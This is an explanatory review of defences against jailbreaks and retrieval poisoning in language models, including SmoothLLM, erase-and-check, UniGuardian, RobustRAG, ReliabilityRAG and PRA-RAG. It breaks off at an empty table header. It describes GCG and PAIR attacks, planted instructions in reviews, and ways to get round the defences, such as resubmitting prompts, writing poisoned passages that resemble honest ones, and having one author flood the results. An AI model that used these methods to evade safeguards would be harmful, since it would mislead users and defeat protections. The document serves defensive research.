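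Text has no comparable measure of how large a change is. One changed word can reverse the meaning of a kettle review, and a rival seller can add as many sentences as the shop's website allows. Language models also write answers of varying length, which can't be counted in a vote the way labels can.

### How SmoothLLM works

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) adapted the voting to jailbreaks in *SMOOTHLLM*. Their defence relies on a weakness of Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a program that appends a string of characters to a harmful request and uses the model's gradients to adjust the string until the model complies. Changing 10% of the string's characters at random could bring GCG's success rate below 1%.

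SmoothLLM applies such changes to every prompt:

1. Make *N* copies of the prompt and randomly change *q*% of the characters in each.
2. Have the model answer every copy.
3. Have a judge label each answer as a jailbreak or as safe.
4. Take the majority, counting a tie as safe.
5. Return a randomly chosen answer that agrees with the majority.

The defence can change scattered characters ("swaps"), change a run of adjacent characters (a "patch"), or insert extra characters. The edits can fall anywhere in the prompt, because the defender doesn't know which part, if any, an attacker wrote.

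When most of the answers are jailbreaks, step 5 returns a jailbreak. An application could refuse instead, since the judge has already flagged those answers. A developer with an accurate judge could even skip the voting and run the judge on the answer to the unaltered prompt.

The judge in the GCG experiments counted any answer as a jailbreak unless it contained a stock refusal phrase, such as an apology. With 20% of the prompt's characters changed, Llama 2 sometimes replied that the question made no sense, and the judge counted this as a jailbreak too. Robey and colleagues used the same judge to score the final answers, so the scores cannot measure how often its mistakes distorted the vote.

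### The original results

Without a defence, GCG's success rate was 98.0% on Vicuna 13B and 52.0% on Llama 2 7B, two open models of the time. SmoothLLM reduced both rates to below 1% when it swapped characters in more than six copies of the prompt. With only two copies and 10% of the characters swapped, the rates fell to 13.9% on Vicuna and 3.1% on Llama 2. Because a tie counts as safe, an attack on two copies has to succeed on both.

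Some headline figures favour the defence because Robey and colleagues tried several values of *N* and *q* and reported the best combination. For a comparison on a standard set of harmful requests, they fixed the settings at ten copies with 5% of the characters changed. That comparison included PAIR, an attack in which a language model keeps rewriting the request in ordinary language until the target complies. The table gives the attack success rates.

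| Attack | Defence | Vicuna | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | None | 58% | 2% | 34% | 1% |
| GCG | Perplexity filter | 1% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| GCG | SmoothLLM | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| PAIR | None | 82% | 4% | 76% | 50% |
| PAIR | Perplexity filter | 81% | 4% | 15% | 43% |
| PAIR | SmoothLLM | 47% | 1% | 12% | 25% |

A perplexity filter did as well as SmoothLLM against GCG without generating any extra answers. SmoothLLM did better than the filter against PAIR, but PAIR still succeeded in nearly half of cases on Vicuna and a quarter on GPT-4.

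Robey and colleagues argue that the attacker has to do most of the computation. GCG makes about 256,000 queries to produce one string, while SmoothLLM typically makes at most 20 to defend against it. However, an attacker can reuse a successful string, and Robey and colleagues tested strings written for one model on others. The defender has to generate *N* answers to every prompt, including honest ones.

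Honest users also get worse answers. On PIQA, a two-choice test of everyday physical reasoning, Llama 2's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 70.3% with 5% patches and 20 copies, and to 62.1% with 5% swaps and ten copies. On OpenBookQA, which has four choices per question, the same swaps lowered its accuracy from 33.8% to 23.2%, about what guessing would give. Robey and colleagues describe the OpenBookQA scores with and without the defence as particularly close, which seems to understate this 10.6-point drop.

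They also propose a variant that returns the answer to the original prompt unless every altered copy produces a jailbreak. In their tests, this restored normal performance on an instruction-following benchmark and stopped attacks about as well as before. These results are hard to reconcile with the description, because if an attack works on the original prompt but on none of the altered copies, the rule as written would return the jailbroken answer.

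### The certificate

Robey and colleagues derive the certificate from α, the chance that a single altered copy defeats the attack. For a given prompt, the copies are independent random draws, so the number of safe answers follows the same distribution as heads in *N* tosses of a biased coin. The defence holds if at least half of the answers are safe, which has probability

Σ C(*N*, *t*) α^*t* (1 − α)^(*N* − *t*), summed from *t* = ⌈*N*/2⌉ to *N*.

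Here C(*N*, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* copies out of *N*, and ⌈*N*/2⌉ is half of *N*, rounded up. With three copies, the sum is 3α²(1 − α) + α³.

To calculate α, they assume that the attack string is "*k*-unstable", meaning that the jailbreak fails whenever at least *k* of the string's characters have changed and works whenever fewer have. Then α is just the chance that enough edits land in the string. If the prompt has *m* characters, of which *m*ₛ belong to the string, and each copy receives *M* edits, exactly *i* of them land in the string with probability

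C(*m*ₛ, *i*) · C(*m* − *m*ₛ, *M* − *i*) / C(*m*, *M*).

Adding these probabilities for all *i* from *k* upwards gives α, apart from a small correction for edits that happen to put the same character back. The formula in Robey and colleagues' paper mistakenly has C(*M*, *i*) as its first term, so the probabilities would not add up to one.

### Allowing for attacks that survive the edits

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, use the correct term and test the assumption itself. They ran GCG and PAIR on the 7B versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna, changed more and more characters, and counted how often the attacks still worked. The success rate never dropped abruptly to zero. For GCG on Llama 2 with swaps, it followed

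success rate after *k* edits ≈ 0.292 · e^(−0.376*k*) + 0.013.

This gives about 30% with no edits and 4.4% after six, and it never falls below 1.3%. Kumarappan and Mehrotra suggest that the string depends on a few critical characters, and that each edit has some chance of changing one. They therefore replace *k*-instability with the weaker assumption that the attack succeeds with probability at most ε after *k* or more edits.

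In one of their examples, the prompt has 240 characters, the last 100 of which are the attack string, and each copy receives 24 edits. They set *k* = 6 and ε = 0.05. On average ten of the edits land in the string, and the chance that at least six do is 97.8%. Counting every copy with fewer than six as a loss,

α ≥ 0.978 × (1 − 0.05) = 0.929.

The defence holds with probability at least 92.9% with one copy, and the formula gives 99.998% with ten. Kumarappan and Mehrotra set a target of 95% and say that ten copies are typically enough. Under these assumptions, two would be enough, because the attack would succeed on both at most 0.5% of the time.

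They call the original assumption overly conservative. It is conservative about copies with fewer than *k* edits but too optimistic about the others. In the same example, with ε = 0, α would be 0.978 and ten copies would fail about once in 45 million prompts. With ε = 0.05, they can fail about once in 48,000 prompts.

The required number of edits depends heavily on how the defence makes them. For patches on Llama 2, the fitted attack success rate falls much more slowly and levels off at 4.3%. Reducing it to 5% would require changing at least 28 characters of the attack string, so 24 edits are not enough.

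### When more copies make things worse

Voting raises the probability of whichever outcome is more likely on a single copy. If α is below one half, the attack succeeds in most votes, and its success rate rises with the number of copies. The table applies the formula to odd numbers of copies to avoid ties.

| α | 1 copy | 3 copies | 11 copies | 101 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.929 | 92.9% | 98.6% | 99.996% | over 99.999% |
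| 0.6 | 60% | 64.8% | 75.3% | 98% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 35.2% | 24.7% | 2% |

With α = 0.4, a single altered copy stops the attack 40% of the time, but a vote of eleven stops it only about 25% of the time. Even numbers of copies do slightly better because ties count as safe (ten copies give 36.7%), but the defence still gets weaker as their number grows. A developer who adds copies because attacks are getting through may therefore make attacks more likely to succeed.

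Averages can hide this problem, because the formula takes the α of one prompt, whereas Kumarappan and Mehrotra fit their curves to success rates over many prompts. Suppose that 93 out of 100 attack strings fail on every altered copy and the other seven work on every copy. The average α is 0.93, close to the value in their example, but a vote stops exactly 93 of the 100 attacks, however many copies it uses. The 99.998% figure is correct only if all the strings are about equally fragile. If a few sturdy strings account for most of the successes that remain after alteration, the true rate is much lower.

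### What the bound does not cover

The image certificate covers every change up to a given size, but SmoothLLM's certificate covers only an existing attack string, and only if that string is as fragile as assumed. An attacker who knows about the defence will look for a prompt that still works on more than half of its altered copies, and SmoothLLM's certificate does not rule out such prompts.

It also covers only one submission. The defence makes new random edits each time, so an attacker can improve the odds by resubmitting the same prompt. If the defence blocks the prompt 95% of the time, 14 submissions give the attacker a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once.

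Character edits do little against a manipulation that depends on meaning. Suppose the shop changes one letter in twenty in the ten kettle reviews. A capable model can still read both the honest reviews and the rival's planted instructions. More edits would eventually make the instructions unreadable, but they would make the honest reviews unreadable too. A judge that looks for forbidden content also would not flag a summary that calls a kettle useless.

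Kumarappan and Mehrotra likewise found that the PAIR attack's success rate generally declined more slowly than the GCG attack's and levelled off higher. The certificate doesn't really fit PAIR, because its formula divides the prompt into a request and an attack string, while PAIR rewrites the request itself.

Robey and colleagues tested an adaptive attack. GCG needs gradients, which a vote over random edits does not provide, so they built a stand-in for SmoothLLM that changes tokens instead of characters. Strings optimised against the stand-in worked no better on SmoothLLM than strings optimised against an undefended model. This shows that one gradient-based method did not transfer well, but it provides little evidence about attackers who revise readable text. Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume that the attacker cannot see the random edits or adapt to the copies while the defence is running.

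### Erasing parts of the prompt

In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) obtain a certificate without assuming that the attack is fragile. Their method, erase-and-check, removes tokens from the prompt to make shortened versions, then runs a safety filter on these and on the full prompt. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

Suppose an attacker adds up to 20 tokens to the end of a harmful request. The method removes the last token, then the last two, and so on up to 20, so one of the shortened versions is exactly the original request. If the filter classifies that version as harmful, the method catches the attack. The certificate therefore covers every possible addition up to the chosen length. How often the method catches harmful requests with additions depends on how often the filter catches the same requests without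 them.

The number of checks depends on where the attacker can put the extra tokens. For a prompt of 100 tokens, defending against additions of up to 20 tokens at the end takes 21 checks. If the addition can be a single block anywhere in the prompt, the number rises to 1,811. If the attacker can scatter tokens freely, defending against just three takes 166,751 checks. Kumar and colleagues consider running time the method's main limitation.

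More checks also mean more false alarms, because one wrong flag is enough to reject a harmless prompt. If the filter wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts and its errors were independent, 21 checks would reject 19% of harmless prompts. The real figure should be lower, since the shortened versions are similar and the filter will tend to judge them alike. Kumar and colleagues found that accuracy on safe prompts falls as the method erases more tokens, especially when Llama 2 is the filter.

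The certificate applies only if the plain harmful request is still in the prompt. If an attacker rewrites the whole request, as PAIR does, erasing tokens cannot uncover the original. The method is also poorly suited to prompt injection, because a filter for dangerous requests would probably pass the injected instructions even if erasing tokens isolated them.

### Changes that preserve meaning

Robey and colleagues suggested replacing the character edits with changes such as paraphrasing. Ji and colleagues (2024) developed this into a defence called SemanticSmooth in *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*. It transforms each copy in a way meant to preserve the meaning, using a trained policy network to choose the transformations, and then combines the results. They tested it on three models, three jailbreaks and two collections of ordinary instructions,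 and report a better trade-off between safety and normal performance than the other defences they compared.

This approach should reduce the damage to honest prompts, because the model no longer has to read misspelt text. It may also help against some jailbreaks in plain language. If an attacker hides a harmful request in a long story, a shorter version may make the request obvious enough for the model to refuse. But planted instructions can survive this rewording just as they survive a single paraphrase, and then all the votes can be wrong at once. The certificate does not apply to reworded copies, because it counts changed characters. Kumarappan and Mehrotra leave changes of meaning and wording to future work.

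### Detecting an attack by hiding words

Lin, Lao and colleagues (2025), in *UniGuardian*, use altered copies to detect attacks instead of outvoting them. They reason that if a few words in a prompt control the answer, hiding those words should affect the model much more than hiding others. In the shop example, hiding a key word of the planted instructions might make the model far less likely to call the kettle useless, while hiding a word from an honest review would usually change little.

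UniGuardian has the model answer the original prompt and then hides a few words in each of *n* copies. For each copy, it measures how strongly the model would still favour the same answer. The comparison uses logits, the raw scores that the model gives each possible next token. If *L*ᵢⱼ is the set of logits for the *j*th token of the answer when the model reads copy *i*, and *L*ᵦⱼ is the set for the original prompt, the shift over an answer of *k* tokens is

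*S*ᵢ = (1/*k*) Σ (σ(*L*ᵢⱼ) − σ(*L*ᵦⱼ))², summed over *j* from 1 to *k*,

where σ is a function that squeezes each score into the range from 0 to 1. UniGuardian then calculates how many standard deviations each shift lies above the average for that prompt. The highest value is the prompt's suspicion score.

By default, UniGuardian makes twice as many copies as the prompt has words. A 118-word prompt gets 236 copies with about four hidden words each, which gives a 99.97% chance of hiding any particular word at least once. Processing the copies in parallel, alongside the answer, cut the average time per prompt from 18.4 to 7.3 seconds on one collection with a 32-billion-parameter model, though the model still has to process every copy. UniGuardian also needs the model's logits, so a shop that receives only text from a closed model cannot use it.

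Lin and colleagues tested the detector on four models and five collections of prompts, counting only attacks that had worked. It had the highest AUROC of the detectors they compared in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and collection. On a public collection of prompt injections, it scored between 0.75 and 0.77, whereas SmoothLLM scored between 0.49 and 0.56, which is about chance.

The comparison is less informative on three of the other collections, because SmoothLLM's scores there depend on an unsuitable judge as well as on the voting. The injected task in these collections was to write an apology. SmoothLLM's keyword judge counts an apology as a refusal, so it is likely to label a successful attack as safe.

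UniGuardian detected human-written jailbreaks very well, with an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.99. In another test, Lin and colleagues trained a language model to rewrite harmful requests more subtly while still getting the victim model to comply. UniGuardian's AUROC fell to 0.67 on these requests. Asking a language model whether to allow the prompt worked better, with an AUROC of 0.81, because the rewritten requests still mentioned recognisably harmful subjects. Lin and colleagues call this an adaptive attack, but they do not describe giving the rewriter any feedback from UniGuardian's suspicion score. An attacker with that feedback might do better. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that UniGuardian isn't designed for attacks that rewrite the entire prompt in another style, because the manipulation then no longer depends on a few words that the detector can hide.

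## Answering from each source separately and combining the answers

Altered copies of one prompt all contain the same planted text. If the shop's assistant instead answers from each of the ten kettle reviews separately, the rival seller's review can affect only one answer.

### Why one document can decide the answer

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program fetches documents that match the user's question, and the model bases its answer on them. Search engines that put a written summary above their results work this way. A standard system puts the question and all the retrieved documents in a single prompt, so text in one document can change how the model interprets the others.

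An attacker's document can contain planted instructions or just a false statement. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested both in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*. They put one poisoned passage among ten and had two small open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B, answer questions and write short biographies. To simulate a strong attacker, they repeated the content within the poisoned passage up to ten times. The models produced the attacker's answer in 66% to 100% of cases with planted instructions and in 37% to 86% with false statements.

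The position of the poisoned document can greatly affect how much damage an attack does. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) tested Mistral 7B on RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent events. Instructions planted in the top-ranked of ten documents lowered the model's accuracy from 64% to 49%. The same attack in the tenth document lowered it to 12%, perhaps because this model gives more weight to text near the end of the prompt.

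The standard test attack comes from *PoisonedRAG* (2024). It succeeded 90% of the time with five texts per question planted in a database of millions. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that this attack works only if the planted texts outnumber the retrieved texts that contain the correct answer. This claim seems too strong, because one planted text is often enough, although extra texts make the attack more reliable. In *PRA-RAG* (2026), Tan, Zheng and colleagues put a single PoisonedRAG text among eight passages, and the attack still succeeded in 18% to 48% of cases against two undefended models.

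### How RobustRAG combines the answers

Xiang and colleagues' defence, RobustRAG, has the model answer from each passage separately. It can't simply count identical answers, because "stainless steel" and "it's a steel kettle" mean much the same but don't match. The simpler version therefore counts keywords:

1. Give the model the question and one passage, and tell it to reply "I don't know" if the passage has no relevant information. Repeat this for every passage.
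2. Extract the keywords from each real answer, counting a word only once per answer.
3. Keep the words that occur in at least μ answers.
4. Have the model answer the question from those words alone.

The threshold is μ = min(α*n*, β), where *n* is the number of answers other than "I don't know". The developer chooses α and β. The model sees no passages in step 4, so planted instructions can reach it only as individual keywords that passed the threshold.

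Keywords lose much of the detail in long answers, so the other version combines predictions from the passages as the model writes. For each new token, the model calculates probabilities from each passage separately, and RobustRAG adds them up. If the token with the highest total leads the runner-up by more than a margin η, RobustRAG uses it. Otherwise, it uses the token the model would choose without any passages. This version needs the model's probabilities, which makes it impractical with many closed models.

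### What two poisoned passages can change

Suppose a shopper asks what the kettle's body is made of, and two of the ten retrieved reviews are from the rival, who wants the assistant to say aluminium. Of the eight honest reviews, four give the answer steel, two steel with some plastic, one plastic and one glass.

In a plain vote that counts only the main material, steel has six honest votes and plastic and glass have one each. The rival controls two votes, so no other material can get more than three. In general, *k*′ poisoned passages can add at most *k*′ votes to the runner-up, so the winner is safe if its lead among the honest answers is greater than *k*′. If the honest answers had split four to three, the rival's two votes could have made the runner-up win five to four.

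The same reasoning works for keywords. With α = 0.4 and β = 4, which Xiang and colleagues use for long answers, ten answers give a threshold of four:

| Word | Honest answers containing it | Most the rival can reach | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| steel | 6 | 8 | always kept |
| plastic | 3 | 5 | the rival decides |
| glass | 1 | 3 | never kept |
| aluminium | 0 | 2 | never kept |

Whatever the rival writes, the model in step 4 receives either "steel" alone or "steel" and "plastic". The defender can run the model on both lists. If both answers are correct, the result is certified for this question.

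The right threshold depends on the number of poisoned passages. For short answers, Xiang and colleagues set α = 0.2 and β = 3, which gives a threshold of two when all ten passages produce an answer. One poisoned passage can't get a new word past this threshold, but two can. A higher threshold tolerates more poisoned passages but also removes more words from clean ones.

When RobustRAG adds probabilities instead, each passage contributes between 0 and 1 to a token's total, so two poisoned passages can narrow a lead by at most 2. Suppose the honest passages give "steel" a total of 5.4 and "plastic" 1.1. The attacker can cut the lead from 4.3 to 2.3, so "steel" still wins if the margin η is 0. If η is 4, the attacker can push the lead below the margin and force the model to fall back on its own guess, but can't choose the token, because that would take a lead of more than 4 for "plastic".

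The certificate does not depend on what the poisoned passages say, so it covers both false statements and planted instructions, even if the attacker knows the whole system. Certified accuracy is the share of test questions on which the answer stays correct whatever the *k*′ poisoned passages contain. Calculating it requires the honest passages and the correct answer, so a shop can use it to assess the system in advance but not to certify an answer it has just given a customer.

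### RobustRAG's results

The table shows results for the keyword version with one poisoned passage out of ten. Natural Questions is a collection of short factual questions.

| Questions | Model | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy | Success of planted instructions, before and after | Success of false statements, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA | Mistral 7B | 71% | 38% | 66%, 15% | 80%, 15% |
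| RealtimeQA | Llama 2 7B | 64% | 34% | 97%, 12% | 76%, 11% |
| Natural Questions | Mistral 7B | 61% | 26% | 85%, 11% | 37%, 12% |
| Natural Questions | Llama 2 7B | 56% | 31% | 93%, 10% | 38%, 9% |

Xiang and colleagues summarise the effect as a fall in attack success from over 90% to about 10%. Attack success exceeded 90% only for planted instructions, and not in every test. The defence caused little loss of accuracy on these questions. On RealtimeQA, Mistral's accuracy was 69% without it and 71% with it.

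Mistral still answered 72% of the RealtimeQA questions correctly under two fixed attacks, but a better attacker might lower that figure. The certified accuracy, which holds against any attacker limited to one passage, is only 38%, so the accuracy against the best such attack lies somewhere between the two. Each test used only 100 questions, which leaves a margin of error of nearly ten percentage points either way.

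Certified accuracy falls as more passages are poisoned. On multiple-choice questions, where RobustRAG becomes a plain vote, it is 71% with one poisoned passage and still above 50% with three. On ordinary RealtimeQA questions, it reaches zero when five of the ten passages are poisoned. Certified accuracy also depends on whether the attacker can only add passages or can alter existing ones. An added passage pushes out the lowest-ranked one, but an attacker who can edit will ruin the most useful one. Certified accuracy on RealtimeQA is 38% when the attacker can only add a passage and 28% when the attacker can edit one. The 38% figure is the relevant one for the shop, because the rival seller can add reviews but can't edit other people's.

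RobustRAG lowers the quality of long answers more than short ones. Another language model scored Mistral's biographies out of 100, giving them 78.4 without the defence, 64.8 with keywords and 71.2 with the better of the two probability settings. RobustRAG took between 1.16 and 3.65 times as long as an undefended system, rather than ten times as long, because each of its ten calls processes only one passage.

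### Removing documents that contradict the majority

ReliabilityRAG uses the separate answers only to decide which documents to keep. A language model trained to recognise contradictions compares every pair of answers. The method then finds the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other, and the assistant reads those documents together. If several sets are equally large, the method picks the one with the higher-ranked documents.

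This preserves the detail that keywords lose. The table gives GPT-4o-mini's results with ten retrieved documents, one of which contains planted instructions. A language model again scored the biographies.

| Defence | RealtimeQA, no attack | Attack at rank 1 | Attack at rank 10 | Biographies, no attack | Attack at rank 1 | Attack at rank 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 49% | 64% | 81.0 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
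| RobustRAG | 71% | 68% | 70% | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 70% | 76% | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |

Shen and colleagues also prove that if at most one fifth of the documents are poisoned, the chance of keeping any poisoned document shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows. With *m* honest documents, the proof requires the contradiction checker to wrongly report a contradiction in fewer than 1/(2*m*) of the honest pairs. That limit is 6.25% for eight honest documents and 1.25% for forty, so the larger sets that strengthen the guarantee also need a more accurate checker. The proof also treats the checker's errors as independent, but a text that misleads the checker about one honest answer may well mislead it about all of them.

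One ReliabilityRAG experiment casts doubt on how much the checker contributes. It reversed each of the checker's decisions with a probability of 50%, which made the output random. With Mistral 7B on RealtimeQA, the system was still right 51% of the time when the attack was in the tenth document, compared with 12% for the undefended system and 60% for ReliabilityRAG with a working checker. Most of the gain in this case must have come from something else, probably reading fewer documents and preferring those near the top.

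The method also assumes that a successful attack produces an answer that contradicts the honest ones. Shen and colleagues give the example of an attacker who wants a product included in a search summary. A list of good kettles that includes the attacker's product doesn't necessarily contradict a list without it. They tested an adaptive attack that exploits this gap with a poisoned document supporting both the true answer and the false one. When the document ranked first, the system selected it for 72.4% of questions, up from 61.4%. Accuracy didn't fall, because the final model usually chose the answer that the other documents supported. They tested this single attack on one model and say that others remain to be tested.

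### Giving trusted sources more weight

For larger collections, Shen and colleagues draw 20 random samples of two documents each, have the model answer from every sample and apply the contradiction test to the samples. In their tests with 50 documents, each document had 90% of the sampling weight of the one ranked just above it, so the top document got about 10% of the draws and the bottom one about 0.06%. When the poisoned document ranked last, it was in the selected material for only 0.8% of questions, mostly because the system rarely read it.

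Shen and colleagues argue that a high rank is some evidence of quality because search engine developers have worked for more than two decades to keep manipulated pages out of the top results. Xiang and colleagues do not rely on rank because attackers can manipulate it, and their certificate holds wherever the poisoned passages appear in the list. Which view is right depends on the search program. A web search engine may consider a site's reputation, but a simple retriever ranks texts by how closely they match the question. An attacker can write a text to match the question, so a high rank from a simple retriever is little evidence that the text can be trusted.

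Other methods try to estimate trust directly. RA-RAG estimates each source's reliability in advance and gives the more reliable ones more weight in a vote. According to Shen and colleagues, nobody has shown that RA-RAG withstands deliberate attacks. CrAM uses a separate credibility score to reduce the model's attention to doubtful passages.

### Averaging the meaning of several passages

PRA-RAG combines passages before the model writes anything. It turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then forms every group of three from the eight retrieved passages, which makes 56 groups, and joins the embeddings within each group. The distance between two groups is the angle between their joined lists. For each group, PRA-RAG finds the smallest angle that takes in more than half of all the groups, and it picks the group for which that angle is smallest.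 It averages that group's three embeddings, giving more weight to passages closer to the question, and gives the model the average in place of the passages. With closed models, which don't accept embeddings, Llama 3 8B first turns the average back into text.

The method relies on most groups containing only honest passages. With one poisoned passage out of eight, 35 of the 56 groups do. With two, only 20 do, which is fewer than half. Tan and colleagues describe their tests as having 20% of the passages poisoned, but 20% of eight is 1.6, which they round down to one, so the true share is 12.5%. Their guarantee can cover at most one poisoned passage in this set-up.

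The guarantee limits how far poisoned passages can turn the selected group's embedding. It doesn't directly address whether the answer is correct, and the limit can be very loose. With the Vicuna 7B model, the average limit under attack was between 1.73 and 2.34 radians. That is more than a right angle (1.57 radians), which means no similarity by this measure, so the guarantee doesn't rule out a complete change of meaning.

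To conclude that PRA-RAG picks a clean group, Tan and colleagues must also assume that every group with a poisoned passage lies some distance from the clean majority. They acknowledge that without this gap, no method based on these distances can guarantee a clean choice. An attacker who knows this will try to close the gap by making planted passages resemble honest ones. Shen and colleagues make the same objection to TrustRAG, an earlier defence that relies on poisoned documents forming their own cluster.

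The measured results are better than the guarantee. The table gives accuracy and then attack success rate when one of the eight passages is a PoisonedRAG text. MS MARCO is another collection of questions, and HotpotQA contains questions meant to require facts from more than one passage.

| Model | Defence | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | None | 26%, 46% | 33%, 18% | 17%, 48% |
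| Mistral 7B | RobustRAG | 66%, 9% | 66%, 12% | 56%, 24% |
| Mistral 7B | PRA-RAG | 62%, 1% | 63%, 1% | 37%, 3% |
| Vicuna 7B | None | 31%, 45% | 35%, 33% | 23%, 43% |
| Vicuna 7B | RobustRAG | 40%, 8% | 40%, 7% | 31%, 10% |
| Vicuna 7B | PRA-RAG | 49%, 1% | 68%, 1% | 49%, 0% |

PRA-RAG almost always stopped attackers from getting the answer they wanted, but with Mistral it gave fewer correct answers than RobustRAG. Tan and colleagues' headline result, 71% accuracy and 1% attack success on MS MARCO, doesn't appear in their detailed results.

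In another test, Tan and colleagues retrieved 20 passages, four of them poisoned. Only 560 of the 1,140 possible groups of three are then clean, so the guarantee no longer applies, yet the attack succeeded at most 3% of the time. They used existing attacks, none designed to defeat PRA-RAG, so the result shows only that the method copes well with known attacks. They also focused on false texts, not planted instructions.

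PRA-RAG took about six seconds per question with Mistral, and Tan and colleagues measured 26 to 27 seconds for RobustRAG. Xiang and colleagues had measured under two seconds for RobustRAG on short questions, so the comparison probably depends heavily on the implementation.

### Questions that no single passage answers

Suppose the shopper asks which of two kettles is quieter. One review gives the first kettle's noise level, and another gives the second's. A model that reads either review alone can't compare the kettles and may well reply "I don't know". RobustRAG then discards that reply. ReliabilityRAG discards the whole review, so the assistant can't combine the two facts in the final step, as it otherwise could have.

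Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG only on questions that a single passage can answer. For questions that need several passages, they suggest splitting the question into parts and applying RobustRAG to each. RobustRAG can also group neighbouring passages, but this helps only if the passages that belong together are next to each other in the ranking. Larger groups leave fewer separate answers to combine, and one poisoned passage can corrupt the answer from its whole group.

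The HotpotQA results are not as bad as this suggests. With no attack, RobustRAG scored 57% with Mistral and 44% with Vicuna, while both models scored 55% undefended. Mistral may have connected the keywords in the last step or already known some of the answers. However, a single PoisonedRAG text succeeded against RobustRAG with Mistral in 24% of cases on HotpotQA, about twice as often as on the other two collections.

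### True answers found in only one source

A rule that removes claims found in only one passage will do so whether the passage is poisoned or honest. Suppose nine reviewers call the kettle safe and one buyer reports that the handle melted. RobustRAG's threshold removes "melted" just as it removed "aluminium", and ReliabilityRAG drops the buyer's review because it contradicts the others. The same can happen to a correction that only one news site has published.

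Allowing the model to answer "I don't know" helps when few sources contain the answer. If only one of ten passages produces an answer, *n* is 1 and the short-answer threshold, with α = 0.2, is 0.2, so RobustRAG keeps the words from that answer. But the threshold is no higher than one whenever five or fewer passages produce an answer, so a single poisoned passage can then get its words past it too. Xiang and colleagues try to certify an answer only when the useful honest passages outnumber the poisoned ones.

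Honest sources may also disagree because the question has more than one reasonable answer. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method then gives only one view and breaks ties in favour of higher-ranked documents. They suggest that a later version could detect several large sets of consistent documents and present each view, or ask the user to clarify the question.

### One author, many pages

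All these guarantees assume a limit on the number of poisoned passages. Tan and colleagues consider large-scale poisoning costly and difficult, and Xiang and colleagues think an attacker is unlikely to control most of the top results of a web search. However, PoisonedRAG uses only five texts per question, and one person can write all five. If the retriever returned them among ten passages, they would make up half, and RobustRAG's certified accuracy would be zero. Among eight passages, they would be the majority, and ReliabilityRAG's search for the largest consistent set could keep all five and remove the three clean ones.

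Shen and colleagues tested their sampling method with up to 20 of 50 documents poisoned and found that its accuracy fell much more slowly than RobustRAG's. However, they poisoned the lowest-ranked documents, and the bottom 20 together receive less than 4% of the draws. If weights follow rank, a few high-ranked pages can affect the answer more than many low-ranked ones. An attacker who controlled the top four pages would have at least one of them in 57% of the two-document samples.

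Counting passages is a good measure of safety only if different people wrote them. If each of ten passages independently has a 5% chance of being poisoned, five or more will be poisoned for about one question in 16,000. If a single attacker instead gets five poisoned pages into the results for one question in 20, half as many passages are poisoned overall, but the guarantee fails almost 800 times as often.

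Honest copying causes a similar problem. Ten news sites may reprint the same agency report, and ten kettle reviews may repeat a claim from the manufacturer's website. RobustRAG, ReliabilityRAG and PRA-RAG treat each set as ten separate passages, although it contains only one piece of evidence. If the original is wrong or an attacker wrote it, all ten will be wrong.

RobustRAG's proof would still hold if each group contained all the passages from one author, because a single attacker could then corrupt only one group. But it is hard to tell who wrote what on the open web, where one person can run many sites under different names. This is easier for the shop, which knows who has bought the kettle. If it counted one answer per verified buyer, the rival would have to buy five kettles to have five answers counted.

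## Voting over repeated answers or several models

Answering from each review separately limits what one poisoned review can do, but prevents the assistant from combining facts from different reviews. The shop could instead leave all ten reviews in one prompt, have the assistant write several summaries and keep the version that comes up most often. It could also give the same prompt to several models. In both cases, every answer in the vote comes from a prompt that contains the rival seller's text.

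### Self-consistency and the jury theorem

A language model usually picks each token partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. Self-consistency, which Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced in 2023, runs the model on a question several times and selects the most frequent final answer. A mistake in one attempt then does little harm, because the other attempts will probably not repeat it.

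The original method needs answers that match exactly, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. Liu and colleagues adapted it for summaries and other free text by turning each answer into an embedding, grouping similar answers and returning the one closest to the centre of the largest group.

The case for such votes goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who published his jury theorem in 1785. Suppose a manipulative input misleads each of five voters with probability *p*, independently of the others. It wins the vote if it misleads at least three of them, which has probability

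10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵.

As with altered copies of a prompt, voting makes the more likely outcome even more likely. The attacker wins the vote 16% of the time if *p* is 0.3, but 68% of the time if *p* is 0.6, when a single answer would be safer.

The theorem also assumes that voters make errors independently. If all five voters always fail on the same inputs, the attacker succeeds as often as against a single voter.

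Real voters fall between these extremes. Suppose that in half of all cases the five voters are either all fooled or all not fooled, and in the other half they err independently. With *p* = 0.3, the attacker wins 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 16%, or about 23% of the time. Adding voters can shrink the second term almost to zero, but the first stays at 15% however many there are.

### One planted instruction, five wrong answers

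A planted instruction can break both conditions of the theorem. It can raise the chance of a wrong answer above one half, and it can affect all the answers at once because they come from the same prompt. Random sampling may then give the shop five differently worded summaries that all call the kettle useless.

Liu and colleagues tested self-consistency on Llama 3.1 8B against the Combined Attack, a hand-written injection that combines several known tricks. They paired six target tasks with eight injected tasks, and the table averages their results over the target tasks. Most scores are accuracy, and attack success is the model's score on the injected task. In best-of-*N*, a separate scoring model picks one of several answers. SecInfer is the defence Liu and colleagues propose.

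| Method | Target-task score, no attack | Target-task score under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
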